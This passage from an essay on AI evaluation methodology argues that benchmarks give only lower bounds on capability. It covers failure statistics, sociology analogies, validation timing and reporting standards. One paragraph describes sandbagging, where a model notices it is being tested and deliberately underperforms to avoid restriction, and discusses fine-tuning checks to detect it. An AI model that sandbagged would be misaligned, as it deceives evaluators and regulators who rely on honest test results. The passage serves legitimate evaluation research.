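Suppose a developer cites such a trial as evidence that its model can't help anyone build a weapon. This claim needs a different kind of evidence from the claim about resolving issues. Let $s(e)$ be a model's success rate when people use method $e$ to get results from it. The method includes the prompts, the tools and any extra training. A determined person will look for the best method, and the tester has tried only one of them, $e_0$:

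$$\max_e s(e) \ge s(e_0).$$

A test therefore sets a lower limit on what people can get out of the model, but not an upper one. A lower limit is enough to support a claim that the model can do a task, provided that the result didn't come from cheating or memorized answers. A single real success proves that the task is possible for the model, though not that it will succeed reliably. A claim that the model can't do a task requires an upper limit.

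Better methods can raise a model's score substantially, as when two changes to the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Even with a fixed method, a model's repeated failure does not prove that it will always fail. If it fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Even at a 1% success rate, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

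Freiesleben and Zezulka examine the same problem in sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. The best score for predicting school grades was 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Before researchers could conclude that nobody can predict such things, they had to rule out too little data, weak methods, and a survey that left out something important. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the families, they learned that one girl with better grades than predicted had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't covered.

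A language model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might recognise that it is being tested and withhold what it can do, perhaps because developers restrict models that score high on dangerous tasks. Sandbagging can produce the same low score as a lack of ability, and repeating the test won't show which one caused it.

Brief extra training may reveal an ability that a model's score doesn't show. If training on a handful of worked examples raises the score sharply, the model probably had the ability already. Kane, Jiao and colleagues used a similar idea to find hidden behaviours. But the examples might also have taught the model something new, so testers should give the same training to a model that is known to lack the ability. They should also try the method on a model that someone has trained to hide a known ability. If the method doesn't reveal that ability,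 its failure to find one in the company's model is only weak evidence that none is there.

Safety comparisons between models have a related weakness. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a model to do something it should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that applying the same procedure to two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. If testers spend a month developing 100 attacks against model A and then try them on model B, B may look safer only because the testers spent no time developing attacks against it.

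A tester can therefore responsibly make at most a limited claim. She might report that skilled people with a given budget, given tools and permission to retrain the model never got its success rate above 2%, and that their last month of work brought no improvement. This is useful to a regulator, but someone may later invent a better harness that raises the success rate above 2%.

### Validation against the clock

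A benchmark designer might object that a full validation could take a year, and by then new models will have made the benchmark too easy. METR's experience supports this objection. Its first developer trial ended in June 2025, and by February 2026 so many developers refused to work without AI that METR had to redesign the experiment.

Wallach and colleagues answer a similar objection, that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them, by saying that this isn't good enough now that so many people use AI systems. That is a reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to produce it.

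Designers can reuse some of the evidence for years, because a definition of "resolve", a survey of ordinary issues and an audit of the software tests don't depend on any particular model. The link between the score and the outside criterion goes out of date, because a new model may pass the tests in new ways, but a small sample is enough to recheck it. If maintainers review 100 patches from each new model, the margin of error is about 10 points, small enough to detect a fall in the acceptance rate from 50% to 25%.

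The critics don't ask for every kind of evidence in every case. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation, more than anyone could follow. Bean and colleagues accept that some benchmarks won't meet every item on their checklist, and ask designers to explain any items they skip. Salaudeen and colleagues would demand much stronger evidence for a claim about medical triage than for one about puzzle games, and Wallach and colleagues also want a higher standard when the stakes are high.

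Their demands overlap enough to suggest a minimum, though none of them names one. A designer should state the claim and define its terms, describe how she chose and scored the items, give a margin of error, and examine some of the errors. If the claim goes beyond the items she tested, she should also offer some evidence from outside the benchmark. Anyone who claims that a model can't do something should also report how hard people tried to make it succeed.

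The company with the coding model might do this in a few weeks. It could take two recent issues from each of 50 private projects, publish its harness and settings, read through the failures and some of the successes, and pay maintainers to review the patches blind. If they accept 44 of the 100, the company can claim that its model resolves between about 34% and 54% of such issues. That is less than the 60% it had hoped for, and a customer whose code is very different from the code in those 50 projects would still need to run her own test.
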